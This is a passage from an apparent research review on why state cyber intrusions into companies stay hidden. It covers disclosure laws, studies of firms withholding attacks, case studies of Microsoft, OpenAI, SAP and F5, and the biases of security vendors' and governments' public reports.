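Five banking trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the rule, arguing among other things that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the government, according to LexBlog. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, then invited comments on the SEC's wider disclosure requirements, so that companies would no longer have to publish immaterial information. The same five associations replied in April 2026 that the SEC should rescind the incident rule or narrow it significantly, as freewritings.law reported. If they succeed,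 no rule in the table will be able to force a company to announce an intrusion in which only code was stolen.

CIRCIA has taken longer. Congress passed it in 2022, after the SolarWinds campaign and a ransomware attack on a fuel pipeline. The law will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its legal deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) describes the rule's scope as still open, so it is unclear which technology companies the rule will cover. CISA's 2024 draft counted a "substantial loss of confidentiality" as a reportable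 incident, which could include a large theft of source code.

The White House was still reviewing the rule on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing form. If companies answer them, CISA may have much better data on tactics than anyone outside government. The law exempts individual reports from public-records requests.

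Neither of the two state laws on frontier AI would normally bring a theft of model weights to light, so the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. That term includes unauthorised access to weights or their theft, but only where death or bodily injury results. A spy who only copies a model injures nobody, so the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of the definition. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have counted a theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. Later amendments brought the definition into line with California's but kept a shorter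 deadline of 72 hours.

### How much do companies withhold?

Researchers have to study withheld attacks through the ones that became public anyway. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) combines two databases to identify 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015, and sorts the attacks by who revealed them.

In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider found out. In the other 86, an outsider discovered the attack and the company either called it immaterial or ignored the reports. Outsiders therefore discovered the attack before the company disclosed it in 133 cases, or 48%. Sometimes the attackers themselves revealed the attack. LinkedIn acknowledged the theft of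 6.5 million encrypted passwords after the hackers posted them online, hoping other hackers would help crack them.

The withheld attacks seem to have been worse. After adjusting for wider market movements, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, a drop small enough to be due to chance. They fell by 3.56% when a withheld attack came to light. Part of this larger fall may be punishment for the secrecy itself, although the result reportedly held after controlling for this. Other measures of damage also suggest that withheld attacks were worse, but the evidence is weaker. Withheld attacks averaged 4.9 on a severity scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.3 for disclosed ones. The losses that companies later quantified came to 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies across both groups gave a figure.

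To explain this pattern, the researchers borrowed a model of disclosure from the economist Ronald Dye. Investors know that a silent company might be hiding something, so they already value its shares a little lower. A manager who cares only about the share price will disclose an attack if the resulting loss is smaller than that existing discount, and hide it if the loss is larger. The dividing line is

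largest loss disclosed = probability that a silent company is hiding an attack × average hidden loss

Disclosed attacks cost 0.72% on average. If those losses were spread evenly between zero and the line dividing disclosed from hidden losses, the line was at twice the average, or 1.44%. The average hidden loss was 3.56%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 40%, which implies that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is roughly a 40% chance that one has happened.

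The precise figure deserves little weight, because the model assumes that investors never discover a hidden attack by themselves, yet the researchers estimated the average hidden loss from attacks that outsiders did discover. They reply that such discoveries are rare enough to ignore. The model is still useful for thinking about espionage. Fraud with stolen credit cards makes people suspicious, but a company whose design has been copied keeps running as before. If investors saw only a 2% chance of a hidden theft, and the average hidden loss stayed the same, the dividing line would drop to 0.07% of the share price, and a manager who followed the model would announce only trivial thefts.

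The companies that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them than those that disclosed, an average of 10 compared with 14, and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. In the group that withheld, 9% were in high-tech industries, a category that here includes drug makers, compared with 22% of the group that disclosed. The researchers treat high-tech companies as more exposed to lawsuits over hidden bad news, but acknowledge that such companies may simply detect attacks faster. Either explanation could also apply to Operation Aurora, where the first companies to come forward were all technology firms.

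Clearer reporting rules seem to help. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on private knowledge of an attack where state law clearly required them to report the attack.

None of this measures state intrusions directly. The 2018 study did not separate states from criminals, and 206 of its 276 attacks exposed confidential records such as card numbers and passwords. It grouped thefts of intellectual property with attacks that took services offline, and that category had only 58 cases. All 47 withheld attacks eventually became public. One of the databases contains thousands of records that don't name the victim, and some may describe attacks that listed companies never announced. Researchers could use these records to study tactics, but they can't check them against a company's filings or share price.

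Hajizada and Moore compared three sources on attacks on listed companies between 2017 and 2022: the companies' annual reports to the SEC, the federal record of health-data breaches, and Hackmageddon, a volunteer-run list of attacks in the news. Hackmageddon had 110 attacks, and the victims mentioned only 46 of them in their annual reports. Companies that were legally required to report a breach to the health department did not always report it to the SEC as well. Of 15 health-data breaches at listed companies, seven appeared only in the health department's record.

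A company that leaves a well-known attack out of its annual report has not kept it secret, and it may honestly have considered the attack immaterial. At the time, the SEC had only issued guidance, and its four-day rule did not yet exist. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how incomplete each source is than of concealment, and it too can detect an omission only if someone else has disclosed the attack.

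Comparing annual reports with Hackmageddon allows a rough capture–recapture estimate of the total number of attacks. In a random sample of 1,300 companies, annual reports disclosed 20 attacks and Hackmageddon listed 11, with 5 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 11 ÷ 5 = 44 attacks. The two lists together contain 26, so about 18 attacks, or four in ten, were on neither. The estimate is fragile because only five attacks overlap. It is also probably too low, because an attack that disrupts business is likely to appear in both the newspapers and the annual report. Attacks that were neither ransomware nor data breaches, the category closest to quiet espionage, were the hardest to cross-check. Of the 13 found across all the sources, 11 appeared in only one.

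Companies can also hide how long they have known about an intrusion. Breach notification laws often set a deadline that runs from the date of discovery, and the company itself reports that date. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. They tracked share sales by company insiders for 45 trading days on either side of the reported discovery date. Sales rose sharply in the ten days before that date, when by the company's account nobody there knew of the incident, and then returned to normal. Similar companies that had not been attacked showed no such rise.

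Extra sales preceded 24% of the incidents and averaged about $1 million. The sellers avoided losses of 4.8% over the following 180 days. Lin and She infer that some companies had moved the discovery date to gain time. Suspicious dates were more common when the incident was severe or the company faced a deadline, and companies with such dates tended to report near the end of the permitted period.

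The 24% does not measure how many companies lied, because some insiders will have sold for unrelated reasons, and a company whose managers falsified the date but kept their shares would look innocent. The study covers only incidents that became public with the company's own account, so it can detect a discovery date moved by days or weeks but not an intrusion that was kept secret. Moving the date later also leads researchers to overestimate dwell time, the period an intruder goes unnoticed.

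Delays are even longer in government data. The study of state attorneys general's records that UNSW BusinessThink describes covered eight states. In California, 65% of the larger breaches from early 2012 had reached the authorities within two quarters, but reaching the same share took three quarters for breaches from late 2021. Across the states, 90% of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people surfaced within a year, while larger ones took up to 18 months. These delays include the time before the company noticed the breach, so it is unclear how much of the wait was deliberate. The records also cover only breaches of personal data that somebody eventually reported.

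### Four thefts from technology companies

Individual cases give a better idea of what companies do when an intruder takes code or research. In three of the four cases below, journalists revealed the theft or its most important details before the company did.

In February 2013 Microsoft announced that malicious software had infected a small number of its computers, and that it had no evidence of any effect on customer data. In October 2017 Reuters reported that, according to five former employees, the intruders had also broken into Microsoft's internal database of bugs, a breach the company had not disclosed. The database described serious flaws in Microsoft's software that it had not yet fixed. Anyone with that information could have used it to attack Microsoft's customers, who did not know they were at greater risk.

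According to Reuters, Microsoft compared the stolen flaws with breaches at other organisations and found no evidence that anyone had used them. Three of the former employees thought the study had too little data to be conclusive. It relied on automatic reports of software crashes, which skilled intruders seldom cause, so the study that reassured Microsoft was least likely to detect the most dangerous attackers. Security researchers have called the group Morpho, Butterfly or Wild Neutron, and disagree about whether it worked for a government.

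Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed a similar loss itself. In 2015 it announced that an intruder had reached its own database of unfixed flaws and had apparently used one of them against Firefox users. The other company's loss became public only because former employees talked.

Like Microsoft, OpenAI kept an intrusion from the public. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but the public learned of the theft only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing anonymous sources. The executives had decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was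 a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

The company's belief that no state was involved gave it a reason not to call the agency best placed to check that belief. The belief may well have been right, and nobody has publicly attributed the theft to a state. A similar theft today would probably not trigger the rules in the table either, unless the company was publicly listed and considered the loss material.

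SAP, the German business software company, kept an intrusion secret for only a few days. On 26 November 2026, the magazine Der Spiegel reported that attackers had stolen employees' authentication tokens and used them to copy and alter SAP's source code on the code-hosting service GitHub. According to Zorz (2026), in *SAP stays tight-lipped on breach of its GitHub environment*, the magazine had seen an internal memo telling staff not to discuss the intrusion outside the company. The German Press Agency reported that SAP had warned employees several days earlier.

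SAP confirmed the next day that it had found suspicious activity, but did not disclose its nature or extent. Journalists learned from inside the company that it had restricted access to GitHub, halted automated development and replaced the digital keys that prove its software is genuine (Antoniuk, 2026, *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*). As of 4 December, SAP had not confirmed that anyone had stolen tokens or changed code, according to Rojas (2026, *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*). Jones (2026, *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code*) described the hackers' origins and motives as unknown, and nobody has publicly blamed a state.

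By the 2018 study's definition, SAP withheld this attack, because it knew for more than two days and outsiders then found out. That seems harsh for a company in the first week of an investigation. Amir and his colleagues anticipated this objection by repeating their analysis with minimum delays of 14, 21 and 30 days, and got similar results. With the 14-day minimum, the share prices of companies that withheld attacks fell by 4.8% in the month after discovery. SAP's short delay is less revealing than its public statement that there was "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer business data". Microsoft had said much the same in 2013, and OpenAI's executives had applied the same test. All three companies treated access to customer data as what the public needed to know about, and disclosure laws have traditionally focused on it too.

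The fourth company, F5, published the news itself. F5 makes BIG-IP, a set of products that manage and protect traffic between the internet and an organisation's systems. On 9 August 2025 it learned that intruders had long-term access to its network, including the system where it developed BIG-IP. They had taken some of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. On 12 September the US Justice Department decided that delaying disclosure was justified, and F5 filed its report with the SEC on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery. It released fixes the same day, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install them.

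The delay provision worked here roughly as its drafters intended. Customers spent two months unaware that a hostile government might know about flaws in their equipment, but they got the warning and the fixes together. F5 attributed the intrusion to an unnamed "nation-state", and Bloomberg reported that people familiar with the investigation blamed China. F5 did not say in its filing how or when the intruders first got in, so the case entered the public record without two of the facts that researchers most need.

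F5 was also the only one of the four companies to blame a state. A dataset limited to publicly attributed state intrusions would therefore include F5 and omit OpenAI and SAP. Whether it included Microsoft would depend on which researchers the dataset's compilers believed.

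## How do security vendors' commercial interests shape their reports?

A security vendor may describe an intrusion even when the victim says nothing, usually without naming the victim. Vendors write most of the public reports on state hackers, partly to win customers, and this motive affects which cases they publish and how they describe them.

### What vendors sell and what they can see

A typical vendor publishes some reports free, sells fuller ones to subscribers, and charges most for protecting a customer's own network. The free reports advertise the paid reports and services. Buyers can't easily tell whether a security product works, so a detailed account of how a vendor's staff caught a foreign spy helps persuade them. "A good report boosts the firm's reputation and helps bring sales leads," Lenny Zeltser, security chief of the software company Axonius, told Cybersecurity Dive.

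Paid threat intelligence (TI) services are seldom open to researchers, and leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for them. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) were able to examine two for *A different cup of TI?* because one of the team was an intern at a company that subscribed to both. Between 2013 and 2018, the two vendors issued 7,308 reports on the topics this customer had chosen. The team found that most vendors release only a small fraction of their reports to the public.

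Even the paid reports cover only what a vendor can see. It learns of intrusions mainly from its software on customers' networks and from the investigations that clients hire it to do. It may never learn that a state broke into a company that uses a different vendor or none.

Bouwman and colleagues compared the two vendors' indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that help defenders recognise an attacker. For the 22 hacking groups that both vendors tracked, an average of 2.5% to 4.0% of a group's indicators appeared on both lists, depending on the type of indicator. Across all groups and topics, over five months of 2018, the second vendor had 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first had 1.3% of the second's. When both listed an indicator, the slower vendor was on average more than a month behind.

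By the capture–recapture formula, these figures would mean that the two vendors together had found about 14% of all indicators. That estimate is probably too low, because the two vendors have different customers. It is also not a share of intrusions, since two vendors can investigate the same break-in and record different addresses. But such a small overlap suggests that neither vendor sees most of what these groups do. Statistics from a single company's caseload, such as the vendor Mandiant's annual figures or AI companies' reports on misuse of their models, have the same limitation.

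Customers do little to make vendors close the gaps in their coverage. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, and found them much more concerned about false alarms, which waste their analysts' time, than about attacks that a service missed. One bank did test four vendors by asking them about an advanced attacker it had encountered. One vendor had nothing, and the other three each had a theory, one of which the bank's own evidence contradicted.

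### A count of 700 public reports

*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) is the most direct study of what vendors choose to publish. It proposes that a case is more likely to become a free report if it has a novel technique, a prominent victim or a prominent attacker. It bases this on vendors' public statements, earlier research and one formal interview with a researcher at a well-known vendor. That researcher said a case had to offer something nobody had reported before, such as a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker knows of it or has fixed it.

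To test the idea, they looked at attacks on civil society, which includes charities, activists and journalists. These victims can rarely afford a vendor's services, and cheap, familiar methods are often enough to hack them. If the three filters are real, vendors should seldom report on these attacks. The team collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from vendors and 71 from independent research centres.

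| How the 629 vendor reports treated civil society | Reports |
|---|---|
| Main subject | 22 |
| Secondary subject, with limited analysis | 30 |
| Mentioned in passing | 30 |
| Not mentioned as a target | 547 |

Of the 629 vendor reports, 82, or 13%, mentioned a threat to civil society. Nobody knows the true share of state hacking aimed at these groups, so we can't judge from that figure alone whether 13% is low or high. Comparisons with other sources are more informative. Only 8 of the vendor reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although by 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had detected control servers for such spyware in 51 countries. When vendors blamed a government for attacking civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres blamed other governments, such as Ethiopia's and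 Mexico's, in 11 of 17 cases.

The team then examined APT28, a hacking group that belongs to Russian military intelligence. It featured in 57 vendor reports, about 9% of the total, which fits the idea that vendors favour famous attackers. Fifteen of those reports mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. Yet when the vendor SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 phishing campaign, civil society made up 36%, second only to the military. The Citizen Lab counted 21% for another campaign.

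The share of reports, 15 of 57 or 26%, measures something different from those counts, although the figures are similar. If a third of a campaign's messages go to activists and journalists, every full report on that campaign should mention them, not just a third of the reports. Only two reports gave civil society priority, which is stronger evidence of neglect.

Two smaller cases show the same pattern. A group that spied on Tibetan activists, on a budget that the Citizen Lab put at about $1,000, got no attention from vendors until it adopted more sophisticated methods and Recorded Future wrote about it. Five vendor reports on another group, Tropic Trooper, discussed only governments and companies as its targets. Yet one of them, by Trend Micro, listed among the attackers' tools a web address that imitated a Tibetan news site, which was evidence of an attack on civil society.

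Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias, because they look for attacks on civil society. Deibert directs one such centre, the Citizen Lab. The researchers also acknowledge that counting what reports contain can't prove why the writers left something out. They found no conclusive evidence of motive, and describe the problem as omission rather than deliberate discrimination.

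In the two paid reporting services that Bouwman and colleagues examined, civil society was the third most covered sector, after government and finance. If other vendors are similar, they see plenty of attacks on civil society and tell their subscribers about them, but don't feature them in their free reports. This gives some reason to doubt a more innocent explanation for the gap, that vendors seldom see attacks on charities because charities seldom buy security products. However, the evidence covers only two vendors, and the category included international organisations, which may have more money than a small charity.

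### What this suggests about technology companies

The study of 700 reports did not count attacks on technology companies, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Unlike a Tibetan charity, a large technology company is rich and famous, and breaking into it may take unusual methods. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's reasoning therefore suggests that vendors report state intrusions into such companies more often than intrusions into other victims.

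A paying client can insist on anonymity. The vendor Kaspersky has acknowledged that it sometimes signs confidentiality agreements with customers before it investigates. It may still publish the intruder's methods, but leave out anything that would identify the victim or even its industry. To take invented figures, suppose a vendor writes up 60% of the intrusions it finds at technology companies and 20% of those at charities. If three quarters of the technology companies refuse to let it mention their industry, while every charity agrees, readers can identify the industry in only 15% of the technology intrusions but 20% of the charity ones. A count by industry would then under-represent technology companies, even though the vendor wrote up a larger share of their cases.

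The paid reports also offer little evidence that vendors concentrate on technology. Technology ranked about tenth of sixteen sectors in the services that Bouwman and colleagues studied, though the customer's choice of topics may partly explain this.

When vendors choose what to publish, the novelty of an attack may matter more than the victim. An intruder who logs in to a famous company with a stolen password gives a vendor little to show off. Vendors still report routine methods, however. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023, most of them by security companies. Malicious documents and targeted phishing were the most common ways in. Zero-days appeared in 204 reports, or 13.5% of the total and 24% of the 839 from which the researchers could extract information on whether zero-days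 were used.

This counts against the claim that vendors publish only exotic cases. It doesn't show that they publish routine cases as readily, since the true share of intrusions that use a zero-day could be 2%. A report may also be novel for reasons other than how the intruder got in. For example, the intruder may have sent an ordinary phishing e-mail and then installed a program nobody had seen before.

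The attacker's fame seems to matter too. In the same 1,509 reports, the ten most active of 446 groups accounted for 21.6% of the campaigns. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) sorted 3,287 names that vendors give to hackers into 977 groups and found that 62% of the groups had only one name, while a few had dozens. The groups with the most names also had the most public reports and the most vendors writing about them.

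Well-known groups may appear in more vendor reports partly because they hack more. But each report on a group also makes the next one easier to write, because other vendors can then recognise the group's published tools. Vendors have no such help with a group that nobody has described. On this reasoning, they are least likely to report a state intrusion into a technology company when an unfamiliar group used a stolen password and the client wants it kept quiet.

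### Why vendors hold back what they know

Vendors sometimes say nothing for years about an operation that several of them have found. The best-known example is Regin, a spying program that probably came from the United States or its allies. It had been infecting networks since at least 2008, including those of Belgacom, the Belgian phone company. Symantec first described Regin publicly on 23 November 2014. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries* that Kaspersky and F-Secure soon followed, and that both said they had been tracking it for years.

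The vendors gave different reasons for the delay. F-Secure's Mikko Hypponen said that particular customers had asked him not to discuss what his company had found on their networks. Fox-IT, the Dutch firm that removed Regin from Belgacom's systems, said it hadn't wanted to interfere with American and British intelligence operations. In *The art of finding Cyber-Dinosaur skeletons*, on its Securelist blog, Kaspersky said that it had found a first fragment in 2012 and needed two years to work out what it belonged to. It added that it never delays protection for its customers, whatever it publishes. Schneier accepted that the companies had probably been blocking Regin since well before 2014, and guessed that none of them wanted to publish an incomplete account. He thought this a poor excuse, because an incomplete account of government malware is often all that anyone will have.

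Competition ended the silence about Regin. According to Schneier, Symantec knew that The Intercept was about to publish. Techdirt's *Security Researchers Withheld Regin Malware Details For 'Global Security' Reasons* (2014) reports that Kaspersky rushed out its report after a journalist's questions suggested that a rival was preparing one. Commercial rivalry can therefore bring cases into the public record as well as keep them out. But it can prompt disclosure only when more than one organisation knows about a case, and the small overlap between vendors suggests that often only one does.

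A vendor may also publish a case without naming the state it suspects. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks reported that a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" had broken into government and critical infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had connected the group to Beijing. According to the Reuters story, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), executives ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. China had recently banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. Palo Alto called any link between the wording and the Chinese rules "speculative and false".

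The published report still contained clues, such as working hours that matched China's time zone. A researcher at the rival vendor SentinelOne said his company had seen similar activity and linked it to China. Three months later, intruders exploited a zero-day in Palo Alto's own firewalls. The company again named no country, although the evidence suggested a Chinese state operation, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*.

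A vendor with offices and customers in China has more to lose by naming China than by naming North Korea, where it has neither. Fear of retaliation has not kept China out of the public record, however, since vendors blamed it more often than any other country in the study of 700 reports. When a vendor does leave out a country's name, the omission matters most to datasets with strict rules. DCID, for example, requires two sources that blame a state, so it can include such a case only if other organisations name the country.

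A vendor's nationality may produce a similar gap. An intelligence manager at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that an American vendor would never report on American spying. "Never" is too strong, since Symantec, an American vendor, published a report on Regin, though it did not accuse Washington. Kaspersky, which is Russian, has published on several Western operations that few others covered, and Chinese vendors have recently begun to name foreign hackers too. Their reports have their own biases but may fill some of the gaps that American vendors leave.

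### What journalists pick up

Many people who compile or read lists of cyberattacks rely on news stories, and journalists choose those stories from the attacks that vendors have chosen to report. In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Maschmeyer and Smeets summarise a statistical study of journalists' choices that they did with Christos Makridis. They examined which features of operations publicly reported by vendors went with more news coverage.

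Operations that used zero-days got significantly more stories. Those against military or financial targets got fewer, which the researchers had not expected. Disruptive attacks got more coverage than spying, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study found no significant effect when the suspected attacker was Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. Together, these features explained only a limited part of the variation in coverage.

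Vendors may still favour the four countries when choosing what to publish, because the study began with operations that vendors had already published and could only detect what journalists did afterwards. Vendors seem more likely to publish a case that involves a zero-day, and journalists seem more likely to cover it once published, so the two effects multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 intrusions use a zero-day. Vendors publish 20% of these and 10% of the others, and newspapers cover half of the published zero-day cases and a quarter of the rest. Newspapers then report 20 intrusions of each kind, so zero-day cases make up half of those reported, although they are only 20% of all intrusions.

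European newspapers also seem to favour attacks that are visible to the public. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* covers outlets in nine EU countries. Since January 2023, attacks that flood a website with traffic to knock it offline have made up 30% of the incidents these outlets reported, but only 15% of those that EuRepoC added to its database. The database is itself built from public sources, so it doesn't show the true share of such attacks, but it draws on a wider range of sources than the newspapers alone. A researcher who relies only on newspapers will probably undercount spying and overestimate the share of it that involves zero-days.

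### What the reports are worth

Without security vendors, outsiders would know about far fewer state intrusions. Vendors supplied 629 of the 700 reports in the 2020 study and most of the technical evidence on Stuxnet. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) estimated that vendors' public research adds 29.6 percentage points to the coverage that defenders of critical infrastructure can get from other free sources. Vendors fund this work for commercial reasons, and victims and universities would mostly not do it.

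Many reports also contain evidence that other people can check. If a vendor publishes a file's fingerprint, anyone with the file can examine it and dispute the vendor's reading. Outsiders could see from the Tibetan address in Trend Micro's own data, for example, what the report's text had left out.

Others can check a vendor's reports only to a limited extent, though. Bouwman and colleagues found that when vendors release a paid report to the public, they usually leave out the list of indicators that subscribers get with it. Only 131 of the 1,509 reports that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues analysed contained YARA rules, which are written in a standard format and let other defenders search for the same malware. A rival can correct a report only if it has evidence about the same intruder. Roa and colleagues note that each vendor keeps its raw data private, partly to protect its customers, which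 makes it hard for two vendors to tell whether they are describing the same group.

The errors that rivals can correct are mostly exaggerations. Vendors have an obvious motive to exaggerate because, as Muller (2024) observes in *Cybersecurity in practice*, the same firms describe the threats and sell the defences. Kaspersky ended its defence of its silence over Regin by inviting readers to subscribe to its paid reports. If a vendor calls a simple phishing attack highly sophisticated, a specialist can read the technical details and disagree, but nobody can do this for a case that the vendor never published. A vendor could accurately describe every case it publishes and still mislead readers who count the cases, because it left out the dull ones.

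## How do governments choose which cases to reveal?

Governments sometimes know of intrusions that the victim and the security vendors have missed. Before the public hears of such a case, officials must identify who was responsible and then decide whether to announce it. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, call the announcement a policy decision. Public attribution, a published statement that a named state or group was behind an intrusion, therefore depends on the government's goals as well as its knowledge.

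### What each kind of release contains

Rupp and Paulus (2023) found in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* that governments attribute cyber operations to other states through political statements, technical publications, criminal charges and economic sanctions, and that the mix differs between countries and over time. Each form must include a different minimum of information.

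| Form of release | What it needs | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment | An identifiable suspect, a crime, and evidence fit for a courtroom | Victims' names, any mention of a state |
| Sanctions notice | The people or companies whose assets banks must freeze | Technical evidence, most victims |
| Technical advisory | Traces or methods that defenders can look for | Victims' names, sometimes the state |
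| Joint attribution | Wording that every participating government accepts | Most of the evidence |
| Declassified assessment | A judgement that the agencies are willing to publish | Sources, individual cases |

Indictments have the strictest requirements. American prosecutors must persuade a grand jury or a judge that there is probable cause, and must be ready to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt in open court. They often can't use material that intelligence agencies collected, because courts can't admit it or the agencies refuse to expose it. Prosecutors also need a person to charge, while diplomats mainly care which state was responsible. In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures without naming any individuals. Prosecutors announced charges against one North Korean hacker in September 2018.

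The US Director of National Intelligence must give Congress an assessment of worldwide threats every year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), recent editions have presented China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the leading threats in cyberspace. That is too general for a researcher to add a case to a dataset.

An indictment may omit a state's suspected role. In November 2017 the United States charged three employees of a Chinese company, Boyusec, with stealing trade secrets from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble. The charges did not allege state sponsorship, although journalists and security researchers had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* seems to have counted these charges among seven cases that year in which one state publicly accused another. A researcher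 who relied only on the indictment's text would have classified the case as an ordinary crime.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

The usual argument against publishing is that it exposes sources and methods. Some American indictments reproduce suspects' photographs, internet searches and chat messages to their superiors, from which a foreign agency can learn something about how the Americans were watching. In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Florian Egloff, a researcher at ETH Zurich, writes that detail helps the attacker, but a government that conceals an incident entirely may lose control of the story if it leaks. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* points out that detail also makes an accusation more believable, because other states, specialists and journalists can check it.

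Diplomacy affects when governments reveal a case and sometimes how. Hinck and Maurer report that the US Justice Department decides independently whether to bring charges, but may discuss when to release them with a few officials from the White House and the departments of State, Treasury and Commerce. When it charged two Chinese hackers in December 2018, it reportedly also wanted sanctions on several companies. The Treasury objected that sanctions would escalate the trade war with China. This case would therefore be missing from a list of state intrusions compiled from sanctions notices, but not from one compiled from indictments.

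Governments also reveal intrusions to discourage certain behaviour. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues that Western countries use public accusations to show which conduct they consider unacceptable. If so, they have less reason to publicise conduct they regard as normal between rivals. The United States has long objected to states stealing trade secrets for their companies, but it accepts that governments spy on each other. In 2015 it emerged that intruders had taken the records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles US government employees' files. Chinese intelligence was probably responsible, but Hinck and Maurer found no charges over the theft, one of the largest known, and think American officials treated it as traditional espionage.

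The distinction is not absolute. In 2017 prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers over an intrusion at Yahoo that the researchers classify as espionage. The officers had hired criminals, one of whom was in Canada, where police could arrest him.

Warning victims is often a reason to publicise an intrusion, but officials can also warn them privately, as the FBI did with DuPont. A public advisory is more useful when thousands of organisations use a vulnerable product, too many to contact individually. Even then, the government may prefer to wait for a fix before publishing, as it did with F5.

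Victims can push for publicity too. From 2011 to 2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic. The hackers' 2016 indictment was largely a response to the banks' demands for public action, according to Hinck and Maurer. A small software company could hardly have applied the same pressure.

### Who accuses whom

Hinck and Maurer counted at least 24 American cases since 2014 that alleged or suggested state responsibility for hacking or online influence operations. The cases were against 93 foreign nationals. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, the four countries in the annual threat assessment, accounted for 21 of the 24 cases, or 88%. They account for 77% of suspected operations in the Council on Foreign Relations tracker, which uses many kinds of source and lists 34 countries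 as suspected sponsors.

The alleged purpose of the hacking also differed by country. Hinck and Maurer describe all the Chinese cases as economic espionage, though their list labels one, over the health insurer Anthem, as data theft. The Russian cases included election interference and attacks on anti-doping agencies. China does steal designs and Russia does meddle in politics, but someone who had only the indictments couldn't tell how much of their other spying prosecutors passed over.

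Officials have drawn conclusions from such counts. In 2019 John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said that 90% of the economic espionage cases it had charged in eight years involved China. He inferred that "the rest of the world isn't doing it", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). Two months earlier, the department had launched a "China Initiative" to pursue these thefts. If prosecutors had been three times as likely to charge a Chinese theft as a theft by another country, the observed ratio of 9 to 1 would correspond to a true ratio of 3 to 1, and other countries would account for a quarter of the thefts. Demers's conclusion would then be wrong, even though China would still be by far the largest thief.

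Trends are just as hard to interpret. Governments seldom accused each other before 2014, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking State Sponsored Cyber Operations*, and the practice spread around the time the United States charged five Chinese military officers. Prosecutors also keep some indictments secret in the hope of making an arrest. Hinck and Maurer believe officials had been holding back several of the many cases unsealed in 2018. A graph of indictments by year would show a surge in 2018 even if hacking had stayed at the same level.

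Both the accusers and the accused are concentrated in a few countries. In EuRepoC's data, governments and companies in the United States make the most attributions, and most attributions point to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Within the European Union, the largest share comes from Slovakia, because a large security company is based there. Hinck and Maurer found no American ally that had brought its own criminal charges alleging state responsibility for hacking. When Dutch officials caught Russian officers trying to spy on the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague in April 2018, they expelled them, and the United States charged them six months later. European technology companies may therefore be missing from criminal cases because their own governments don't bring such charges.

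### What the APT10 indictment added

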